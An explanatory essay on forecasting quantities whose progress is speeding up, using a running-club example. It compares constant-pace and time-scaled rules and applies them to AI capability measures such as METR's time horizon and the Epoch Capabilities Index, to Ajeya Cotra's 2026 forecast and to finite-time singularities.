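# Forecasting when progress is speeding up: extending the recent pace or shortening the time for equal progress

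## Pace, acceleration and the forecast for the next period

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity from its own past values, without a theory of what drives it. Economists use it for national output, epidemiologists for case counts, and AI researchers for the test results of successive AI systems. When the quantity rises steadily, the forecaster only has to extend the line. Forecasting gets harder once the rise speeds up, because the same past values then allow more than one reasonable forecast, and these forecasts soon differ widely.

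Suppose a running club opens with 100 members, gains another 100 in 24 months, and gains 100 more in the following 12 months, so that it has 300 members after three years. The treasurer expects 100 new members in the next 12 months because the last 12 months brought 100. The secretary expects more. The time needed to gain 100 members has just halved, so the next 100 should arrive in six months and the club should have well over 400 members within 12 months. Both use the correct membership figures, but the treasurer assumes that the number of new members per year stays fixed, while the secretary assumes that the ratio between one wait and the next does.

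The treasurer made a constant-pace forecast, in which the next period brings as much progress as the last period of the same length. The secretary made a time-scaled forecast, in which the next gain of the same size takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. That fraction, called the shortening factor, q, is 12/24, or 0.5, in this case. When q is below 1, equal gains are coming faster.

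### Level, pace and acceleration

The level is simply the value at a given date. The pace is the amount of progress per unit of calendar time, on a stated scale. Acceleration is an increase in the pace, which is a stricter use of the word than the everyday one, where it often means only that something is still rising fast. If the club's first 100 recruits joined evenly over two years, its record looks like this:

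| Year | Members (level) | Change over the year (pace) | Change in the pace (acceleration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 150 | 50 | – |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 300 | 100 | 50 |

The club grew every year but accelerated only in the third. The pace is the first difference of the series, Y(t) − Y(t−1). The acceleration is the second difference, Y(t) − 2Y(t−1) + Y(t−2), which is the change in the pace from one period to the next. In year 3 the acceleration was 300 − 400 + 150 = 50. In *Slides on ARIMA models*, a set of teaching slides on a standard family of forecasting methods, Nau warns against confusing the second difference with the change over two periods, which for the club would be 300 − 150 = 150.

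Each round of differencing also leaves one fewer value. Four membership counts give three values for the pace and two for the acceleration. Only one of those two differs from zero, and the secretary's confidence is based on it alone.

A forecaster could also extend the last column of the table and let the pace rise by another 50, which gives 150 new members and a total of 450. Unlike the secretary's rule, this one adds a fixed amount to the pace each year, whereas a time-scaled forecast shortens each wait by a fixed proportion.

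### Exponential growth is a constant pace on a logarithmic scale

Many quantities grow by multiplication. If something doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, its yearly increases are 1, 2 and 4, so it keeps accelerating on an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the same series rises at a constant pace of one doubling a year, so its acceleration is zero.

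The pace of growth in such quantities is usually stated in doublings per year or as the inverse, the doubling time. The doubling time is constant in exponential growth and keeps getting shorter in superexponential growth. On the logarithmic scale, only superexponential growth counts as acceleration.

| Year | Exponential quantity | Doublings that year | Superexponential quantity | Doublings that year |
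|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 64 | 3 |

A headline about "explosive" or "exponential" growth does not by itself mean that growth is accelerating in this sense, because the quantity may be growing just as it always has. The opposite mistake is to draw a straight line through raw numbers that are in fact multiplying. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter of lecture notes, illustrates this with confirmed Covid cases in the United Kingdom. A straight line through the counts from 15 to 25 February 2020 implied about 0.002 extra cases per million people each day. A straight line through the logarithm of the counts gave far higher forecasts and fitted much better from the end of February to the middle of March.

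How much the running club's growth sped up depends on the unit of measurement. The club took two years to grow from 100 to 200 members and one year to grow from 200 to 300, so its pace doubled from 50 to 100 members a year. The first gain was one doubling in two years, or 0.5 doublings a year, and the second was about 0.58 of a doubling in one year, so the pace in doublings rose by about 17%.

### The time horizon

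The most detailed recent disputes about acceleration concern AI, where forecasters rely on two measures. One is the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

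They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One that takes a person three seconds is to pick the shell script out of four file names. One that takes eight hours is to rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. METR then hired professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts; for 21 tasks without such attempts the researchers estimated it. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, with automatic scoring, and for each system the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

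p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns zero into one half. When t equals h the bracket is zero, so h, the system's time horizon, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose, for illustration, that h is two hours and β is 1, with logarithms to base 2. The system then completes two-hour tasks 50% of the time, one-hour tasks 73% of the time and four-hour tasks 27% of the time.

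The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. The natural unit of progress is therefore a doubling, meaning the same success rate on tasks twice as long. A doubling does not make a system twice as useful. METR (2026) cautions that a doubled horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure then requires more human labour.

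A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an AI system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon means that a system succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, not on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

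The human baseline is a skilled person who is new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested real tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The subject makes an even larger difference, with METR reporting horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

METR also has little data on long tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, the revised version from January 2026, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of those 31. Since May 2026, METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that task set.

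### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Unlike the time horizon, which needs human timings for every task, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs none. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds it from AI models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. But the scores of models that have taken several benchmarks can be used to link those benchmarks, much as an examiner can work out which of two exams is harder from the results of pupils who sat both.

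Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's questions range in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known results, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Release dates and computing power play no part in the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

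The formula does not fix the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixed the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 150. One point is thus a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it is meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, differences in capability can be compared, and so can the pace of progress in different periods.

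Scores on actual tests make the 20 points easier to picture. In data from Epoch AI, the model at 130 scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 1% on the much harder FrontierMath. The model at 150 scored 87% and 25%.

Epoch AI intends a gain of 10 ECI points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this by analogy with IQ, where the equal intervals likewise come from the assumptions of the statistical model. The objection has some merit, because the formula guarantees only that, on a given benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Whether that amounts to an equal step in ability is a judgement, and an acceleration measured in ECI points depends on that judgement too.

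Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale correlates closely with the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When the ECI launched, one doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly five ECI points. As long as that relation holds, a constant pace of progress appears as a steady rise in the ECI and as exponential growth in the time horizon.

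Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, called AECI. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's blog post, AECI uses the same method but adds results from the company's internal benchmarks. Because the underlying tests differ, AECI values should not be compared directly with scores on the public leaderboard.

### Naive models as a minimum standard

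Economists were asking how to judge forecasts of a growing series long before anyone measured AI systems. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, describes two deliberately simple benchmarks. The "same level" model, N1, uses the current value as the forecast for the next period. The "same change" model, N2, adds the most recent change to the current value. For the running club, N1 gives 300 members next year, and N2, which is the treasurer's constant-pace forecast, gives 400.

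N1 can be hard to beat. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* gives the example of deportations from the United States, which numbered 332,227 in 2016 and 337,287 in 2018, after a change of president.

The table of differences shows when each model does well. If the treasurer had used N1 in year 2, the forecast for year 3 would have been 200, which misses by 100, the pace in year 3. N2 would have forecast 250 and missed by 50, the acceleration. In any series, N1 misses by the next period's pace and N2 by its acceleration. N2 is therefore more accurate as long as the change in pace is smaller than the pace itself, and much less accurate when growth turns into decline. If the club slipped to 290 members next year, N1 would miss by 10 and N2 by 110.

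Zarnowitz found this pattern in American data for 1953 to 1963. For gross national product, which rose fairly smoothly, the root-mean-square error was $24.6 billion with N1 and $19.3 billion with N2. For industrial production, which swung more, N2 did worse, with an error of 11.8 index points against 10.6 for N1. A third version, which adds the average of all past changes rather than the latest one, beat both models on both series, with errors of $15.3 billion and 9.9 points.

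Zarnowitz called such models "minimal standards" because a forecast that does worse than they do is poor, but one that does better isn't necessarily good. *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969) turned the idea into a ratio, the mean squared error of the forecast divided by that of an extrapolation from the series' own past. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was less accurate than a quick, easy method available to anyone with the recent figures. The absolute error alone can't show this, because missing by $10 billion may be excellent for an erratic series and dismal for a smooth one.

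Zarnowitz examined eight sets of professional annual forecasts of gross national product. All were more accurate than N1 and N2, but one was less accurate than extrapolating the average past change, and another was only slightly more accurate. Professional forecasters also tended to be cautious. Mincer and Zarnowitz counted 64 forecasts for years in which gross national product rose, and 43 of them put the rise too low.

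The average-change model got the trend about right, but it gave almost no indication of when growth would quicken or slow. It predicted nearly the same increase every year, and the correlation between its predicted changes and the actual ones was only 0.18, compared with 0.64 to 0.90 for three sets of professional forecasts. A time-scaled forecast is meant to predict these changes in pace, but it needs an extra number, the shortening factor. Whether to include that factor depends on whether it yields smaller errors than "same change" in periods the forecaster did not use to estimate it.

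## Assuming the recent pace continues

To make a constant-pace forecast, the forecaster picks a stretch of the recent past (the window), measures how much the quantity rose in it, and projects the same rise per year forward. If Y(t) is the latest value, T the length of the window and H the distance to the forecast date, then

forecast = Y(t) + H · (Y(t) − Y(t − T)) / T

The running club's treasurer used a 12-month window, in which the club gained 100 members, and forecast 400 members a year later. A three-year window would have given a gain of 200, or about 67 a year, and a forecast of 367. Both forecasts assume that the recent pace continues, but they measure that pace over different periods.

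When a quantity grows by multiplying, the forecaster measures its gain in doublings and follows the same steps. METR does this for the time horizon by fitting an exponential trend, which doubles at a constant pace. It chose an exponential because that curve matched models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date.

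### How long the window should be

A short window makes the forecast sensitive to noise. If each reading can be off by 3 points, the gain between two readings can be off by 6. That is an error of up to 6 points a year over a one-year window, but only 1.5 over a four-year window.

A long window gives an outdated pace. If the pace rises steadily by an amount a each year, the average over a window of T years equals the pace at the window's midpoint, T/2 years ago, which is a·T/2 below the current pace. A two-year window therefore gives the pace of one year ago, and a four-year window the pace of two years ago. Fitting a line through evenly spaced readings, instead of joining the first to the last, reduces the noise but not the delay.

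The pace also keeps rising after the measurement ends, so its average over the coming period will be a·H/2 above the current pace. In total, the forecast pace is too low by a·(T + H)/2.

Take an index that now rises at 20 points a year, with a pace that has been going up by 4 points a year every year. Over the next year it will rise by 22 points. If each reading can be off by 3 points, the choice of window has these effects:

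| Window | Pace from exact readings | Shortfall against 22 | Largest error from noise | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 19 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 1 year | 18 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 years | 16 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 years | 12 | 10 | 1.5 | 11.5 |

The two-year window has the smallest worst-case error here. More exact readings or a faster acceleration would favour a shorter window, and statistical error formulas for extrapolation can refine the choice. Noise makes some forecasts too high and others too low, but the delay makes every forecast too low for as long as the acceleration lasts. Someone who used the two-year window every year would forecast about 6 points too low each time.

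### When the rule is right

The treasurer may well be right. Suppose the club gained 50 members a year until it opened a second training evening, and has gained 100 a year since. The second evening raised the pace once and will not raise it again, so the best forecast for next year is another 100. The secretary's forecast, which assumes each wait will be half as long as the last, would be far too high. But the window has to start after the change. The three-year window includes years at the old pace, so it gives 67 members a year, which is too low.

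A short record also favours the treasurer. One successful recruitment drive could have caused the single change of pace in the club's figures.

The rule's errors are also small over short periods, even when progress really is accelerating. With a one-year window, the forecast for the index above is 0.6 points too low after three months, when the index has gained about 5 points. It is 4 points too low after one year, when the gain is 22 points, and 24 points too low after three years, when the gain is 78.

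### Underestimating steady exponential growth

People who forecast without a formula often do worse than the constant-pace rule. They tend to underestimate exponential growth, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In an experiment that much of the later work builds on, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people a short series of numbers, or a graph of one, and asked them to extend it by intuition. A typical series in this research is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the series reaches about 22,000 after five more steps.

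Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the 1975 result with a simple model. If the true series is y = e^(bx), where b is the growth rate, most people extrapolated as if b were only about 20% of its real size when they saw numbers, and about 4% when they saw a graph. For the series above, this means multiplying by about 1.22 at each step instead of 2.72, which leads to an answer of roughly 400. From a graph the answer would be about 180. (The model also has a factor for a person's general willingness to name large numbers, which these two figures leave out.)

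Timmers and Wagenaar then gave 35 students in Utrecht falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403. This time the median student accounted for more than half of the growth rate, and the best quarter of the answers were about right. In a falling series, the numbers shown already include most of the change, and zero limits how far off a guess can be.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that people forecast exponential growth less accurately when given more data points. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, they showed 128 psychology students in Leiden the same rise in three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven, and so closer to the truth. This is probably because people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink as more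 values fill the same interval. In earlier experiments, people asked to extrapolate one year at a time applied the same multiplier at every step, so they understood that the series multiplies, but their multiplier was too small.

Hamann (2022) argues in *On getting it right by being wrong* that an influential and still widely cited study of how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth has serious flaws. But newer experiments with different tasks, several of them prompted by the Covid pandemic, have also found that people underestimate such growth.

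In March 2020, Schonger and Sele told Swiss university students that a country had 974 infections, growing by 26% a day, and asked how many it would have in 30 days (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). The correct answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the students answered too low. Adding the first day's 253 new cases every day would give about 8,600, so the median answer was much closer to the result of linear growth than to the correct one.

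Other students saw the same growth described as a doubling time of three days. Their median answer was higher, at 256,000, but 67% of them still answered too low. Asking how long it would take to reach a million cases improved the answers most. The median answer was then correct, at 30 days, whether students had the growth rate or the doubling time. With the doubling time, only 21% underestimated the growth.

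It is less clear whether a warning helps. Schonger and Sele found that students who knew about the bias still fell for it. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, had more success with American participants. In their first study, people guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In the second, a three-sentence warning partly corrected such guesses. But the warning included the doubling time of three days, which may have helped more than the caution did. In a third study, everyone knew the doubling time, and those who forecast 15 days ahead in three-day steps gave estimates 173% higher than those who answered at once.

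Plotting growth on a logarithmic scale, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, can also help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 participants during the pandemic, people underestimated growth most when the graph had an ordinary scale and the epidemic was well advanced. With a logarithmic scale, some of their predictions came close to the true value. This fits the finding of Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, that 521 people extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias.

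In the tasks that gave people a fixed growth rate or doubling time, the correct answer assumed a constant pace, counted in doublings. Those tasks therefore test whether people miss a constant growth rate, but not whether they miss a rising one, which is a separate mistake. In the earlier superexponential series 1, 2, 8, 64, the value doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and three times in the third. Someone who adds the last increase of 56 again forecasts 120 and misses the multiplication altogether. Someone who expects three more doublings forecasts 512 and shows no exponential growth bias, but that forecast is still only half the correct value of 1,024 if the number of doublings rises by one again.

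### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

A forecaster who thinks in doublings can still predict too little progress. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI progress and now works at METR, discovered this in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she reviewed predictions she had made on 14 January for the end of the year.

In January the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and at that pace the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

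On 20 February METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after its predecessor, at about 14.5 hours. METR corrected a modelling error on 3 March, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the exact number literally, but the model had also solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that AI systems would fail at half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of it.

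Cotra's starting value was sound, but the pace she used was out of date. The original trend, a doubling time of 212 days (seven months), came from models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The middle of that window is early 2022, so if the pace was rising steadily, she was using one that was almost four years old. In her footnotes, Cotra gives a doubling time of 118 days (about four months) from 2024 on, and about 3.5 months in 2025 alone. She also notes that the five hours should count from 24 November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, rather than from the beginning of January.

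The table gives the horizon each doubling time implies for 31 December 2026, starting from five hours. The last row uses the doubling time that press reports gave for METR's November 2026 update.

| Doubling time | Counting from 1 January 2026 | Counting from 24 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 49 hours |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours | 64 hours |

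Cotra's median was much closer to the seven-month trend than to either of the faster ones, and a four-month doubling time alone would have reached her 80th percentile. She concluded that she would probably have done better to forecast the next year from just the previous one.

Extrapolating from an even shorter window would have overestimated progress. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. That is 1.2 doublings, or one about every nine weeks, and at that pace the horizon would have passed 200 hours by November. The interval for Opus 4.6 was also too wide to establish a pace from that window. Its lower end was about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5, which would mean no progress, and its upper end implied a doubling every three weeks.

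METR's latest measurements appeared on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At 40 hours, a working week is well above Cotra's median and at her 80th percentile, with six weeks of the year left.

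It is also three doublings up from five hours, in slightly less than 12 months. By 20 November, a seven-month doubling time would have produced a horizon of 16 hours, a four-month one 39 hours and a 3.6-month one 49 hours. The comparison is not exact, because METR had since changed the test. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Still, the reported doubling time is almost the same as 2025's. A constant-pace forecast with a one-year window would have been fairly accurate, while the seven-month trend would have given less than half the measured horizon.

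In her March review, Cotra guessed that by the end of 2026 the horizon would exceed 100 hours on software tasks like those in METR's suite, if anyone could still measure it. She also wondered whether the measure would still be very meaningful for tasks that take several weeks, because people can split most very long projects into shorter pieces. The horizon would have to more than double in six weeks to go from 40 hours in November to 100. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 52 hours.

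## Shortening the time for equal progress

The running club's secretary expects the next 100 members to join in half the time the last 100 took. Someone else could agree from the same record that the pace will keep rising, but expect those members two or three months later than the secretary does. Several forecasting rules are consistent with a rising pace, and their forecasts differ greatly over a year or more.

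### Four forecasts from two intervals

One unit of progress here is 100 members. The club took 24 months to gain one unit and 12 months to gain the next, and it now has 300 members.

If the pace stays constant, as the treasurer assumes, the club keeps gaining one unit a year. The next unit takes 12 months and the next three take 36.

A second forecaster might assume that the pace rises by a fixed amount every year. The average pace was 0.5 units a year over the first two years and 1 unit a year over the third. Each average is the pace at the midpoint of its period, so the pace was 0.5 at the end of year 1 and 1 in the middle of year 3. It rose by 0.5 in a year and a half, which is 1/3 per year. By the end of year 3, half a year later, it had reached 1 + 1/6 = 7/6 units a year. Over the next x years the club therefore gains

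7x/6 + x²/6

units. The first term is what the present pace would bring, and the second is the effect of its further rise. One year brings 8/6, or 1.33 units. For a gain of one unit, x² + 7x must equal 6, which gives x = 0.77 years, or 9.3 months. For three units it must equal 18, which gives exactly 2 years.

This rule yields 133 new members next year. The club's table of differences gave 150, by adding another 50 to the last yearly figure. In that calculation, the pace stayed flat for two years and then jumped, whereas under this rule it rises gradually throughout.

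A third forecaster might multiply the pace by a fixed factor g every year. If the club gained y units in its first year, it gained yg in the second and yg² in the third. The first two years together brought one unit and the third year brought one, so

y + yg = 1 and yg² = 1

Both expressions equal 1, so g² = 1 + g, and the positive solution is g = (1 + √5)/2 = 1.618. Next year's gain is 1.618 times this year's, or 1.62 units. When a pace grows exponentially, the total gain after x years is proportional to g^x − 1. Choosing the constant so that the first year brings 1.618 units gives

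2.618 · (1.618^x − 1)

Progress reaches one unit when 1.618^x = 1.382, after 0.67 years (8.1 months), and three units when 1.618^x = 2.146, after 1.59 years (19 months).

The secretary's rule needs the least arithmetic. The next three units take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 10.5 months in total. The fourth takes about three more weeks and arrives after 11.25 months. Each later unit takes half the time left in the year, so each one arrives before the year ends.

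| Rule | Next unit | Second unit | Third unit | All three | Gain over the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pace | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 36 | 1 unit |
| Pace rises by a fixed amount per year | 9.3 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 24 | 1.33 |
| Pace rises by a fixed factor per year | 8.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 19 | 1.62 |
| Time halves with each unit | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 10.5 | unbounded |

The slowest forecast for the next unit is only twice as long as the fastest, but the forecasts for the coming year range from one unit to infinitely many. The lower three rules all reproduce the club's two intervals exactly, so we can't use the record to choose between them.

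The forecasts differ in the shortening factor, q. The club's second gain took half as long as its first, so q was 0.5, and the secretary keeps it there. If the pace grows by a fixed factor, q is 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 over the next three units. If the pace grows by a fixed amount, q is 0.77, 0.85 and 0.88. In both cases the club keeps accelerating, but each wait shrinks by a smaller proportion than the one before. Anyone who keeps q at 0.5 is therefore assuming much more than continued acceleration.

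Shorter waits for equal gains also don't imply shorter doubling times. If the club's pace rises by a fixed amount each year, membership takes 24 months to go from 300 to 600, but about 32 months to go from 600 to 1,200. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025), a paper on detecting superexponential growth, explains why. The doubling time gets shorter only if the relative growth rate, which is the pace divided by the level, rises. The club's relative growth rate would fall from 39% a year at 300 members to 31% at 600, even though its pace would rise from 117 to 183 members a year.

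### The sum of shortening intervals

The secretary's arithmetic works for any shortening factor. Let T be the time the last gain took. The next gain takes qT, the one after it q²T, and so on, so the next n gains together take

S = qT + q²T + … + q^n·T

Multiplying everything by q moves each term one place along:

qS = q²T + q³T + … + q^(n+1)·T

Subtracting the second line from the first removes every term except the first and the last. That leaves S − qS = qT − q^(n+1)·T, and therefore

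S = qT · (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

For the club, T is 12 months and q is 0.5, so three gains take 12 · (1 − 0.125) = 10.5 months, as before.

When q is below 1, q^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time approaches qT/(1 − q) but never exceeds it. Infinitely many gains therefore fit into a finite period. When q is 1, the formula doesn't apply because it would divide by zero, but n gains take nT. When q is above 1, each wait is longer than the last, and the total time has no upper limit.

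If the last gain took 12 months, different shortening factors give these results:

| q | Next gain | Next 3 gains | Next 10 gains | All later gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11.4 months | 33 months | 91 months | 19 years |
| 0.9 | 10.8 months | 29 months | 70 months | 9 years |
| 0.8 | 9.6 months | 23 months | 43 months | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 10.5 months | 12 months | 1 year |

Changing q from 0.9 to 0.8 brings the next gain forward by about five weeks, but the end of the whole series forward by five years. The end date moves so much because the denominator, 1 − q, doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Anyone who estimates q from a few noisy intervals could easily be off by 0.1, which hardly affects the forecast of the next gain but makes the end date almost meaningless. In the AI 2027 scenario, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so q is 0.9.

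### Finite-time singularity

The date on which the sum runs out is a finite-time singularity, a date at which a formula's value becomes infinite. For the club it lies 12 months ahead. After n units the secretary's rule has used 12 · (1 − 0.5^n) months. Solving for n gives the number of units gained after t months:

n = log₂(12 / (12 − t))

After 6 months this is 1 and after 9 months it is 2. At 12 months the formula divides by zero.

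For most of the year, though, the values look ordinary. One day before the end, the formula gives about 8.5 units, or 850 new members. One second before the end, it gives about 25 units, or 2,500 new members. That total isn't absurd for a year, but under the rule, the last 100 join in about one second.

If each unit is a doubling, the quantity itself grows by a factor of 2^n, which here equals 12/(12 − t). That curve is a hyperbola, so growth in which each doubling takes half as long as the last is called hyperbolic. According to ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013), the world's population grew this way during the second millennium, and a hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to it in 1960 reached infinity in 2026.

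Faster-than-exponential growth doesn't have to end in a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors, gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, the quantity outgrows every exponential curve but is still finite on every date. The pace goes up by a fixed amount each month, which is the second forecaster's rule applied to a logarithmic scale.

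Waits can shrink towards zero and still add up to a total that grows without limit. The club's intervals of 24 and 12 months also fit the series 24/1, 24/2, 24/3, 24/4 and so on, in which the next waits would be 8, 6, 4.8 and 4 months. The next two waits add up to 14 months, the four after those to about 15, and the eight after those to about 16. Each group contains twice as many waits as the group before and always lasts longer than a year, so the total has no limit. In this series q, the ratio of each wait to the one before, rises towards 1. After a few units, the forecast is almost the same as the one with a fixed yearly factor, which gave waits of 8.1, 6.1 and 4.9 months.

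*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the general condition for progress that comes in steps to reach a singularity, where it becomes infinite in a finite time. The times for the steps must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to an infinite one. Equal gains always meet the second requirement. The first is harder to meet, and the paper illustrates it with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the model, computers do the research that doubles their own speed, so the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third half a year, and their speed becomes infinite after four years. If every step took at least some minimum time, there would be no singularity, however large the gain from each step.

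Both requirements concern the whole infinite series. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, measurements over a limited period therefore can't show whether a process is heading for a singularity, unless we already know what kind of formula it follows. The club's two intervals are an extreme case, since they fit one rule that leads to a singularity and at least three that don't.

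### Good for a step or two, absurd over many

Almost every process has a minimum time for each step. Suppose the club needs at least a month to recruit and register 100 people. The next three units of 100 still take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, because these times are all longer than the minimum. After that each unit takes a month, so the year ends with 4.5 units instead of infinitely many. If the minimum is one day, the year ends with about 9.4 units. The forecast for the next unit is six months in either case, but the forecast for the year depends mainly on the minimum, which can't be estimated from the past intervals.

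A small program that Craig Gidney describes on a computer science blog shows the same thing. It prints the word "bee" again and again, waiting ten seconds the first time and then dividing each wait by 1.15, which makes q about 0.87. The waits add up to about 77 seconds, so in theory even the trillionth word appears within that time. But if the computer takes a millisecond to print each word, the program follows the rule exactly for 66 waits and then can't keep up.

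An impossible end date is therefore no reason to reject a rule for the next step, though it does show that the rule must fail at some point before that date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, write that in finite systems various frictions usually slow hyperbolic growth long before the singularity, which turns the curve into an S-curve. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues, in defence of hyperbolic models, that a rule may still cover a great deal of progress even if it fits for only a short time, because so much of the progress happens in that time. The club's figures support this. If the secretary's rule held until one day before the end of the year, it would cover more than eight units, four times as many as the club gained in its first three years.

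Some measures can become infinite. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which is infinite for a machine that never fails, even though its success rate is only 100%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies this to the time horizon, which would become infinite if an AI system completed every task of the tested kind, however long. Such a system could still lack abilities that the tasks don't test, so a singularity in a forecast of the time horizon needn't mean unlimited ability. The forecaster would still have to explain how the system could become perfectly reliable by the date of the singularity.

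### Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil (2001) makes a well-known case against extending the recent pace. People with what he calls the "intuitive linear" view expect progress to continue at its current rate. Even people who have lived through a speed-up tend to think this way, he argues, because recent experience dominates their memory and a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. Kurzweil defends the "historical exponential" view, in which the rate of progress itself keeps growing. He estimated that this rate was doubling every decade.

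The linear view is a constant-pace forecast. Kurzweil's alternative doubles the pace every decade, or increases it by about 7% a year. It is not a time-scaled forecast, and it has no singularity.

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives the human genome as an example. In 1990 some biochemists doubted that anyone could read the whole genome in 15 years, since they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At that pace, the work would have taken 10,000 years. If the amount read had doubled every year, it would have taken less than 14 years. The project finished slightly ahead of its 15-year schedule.

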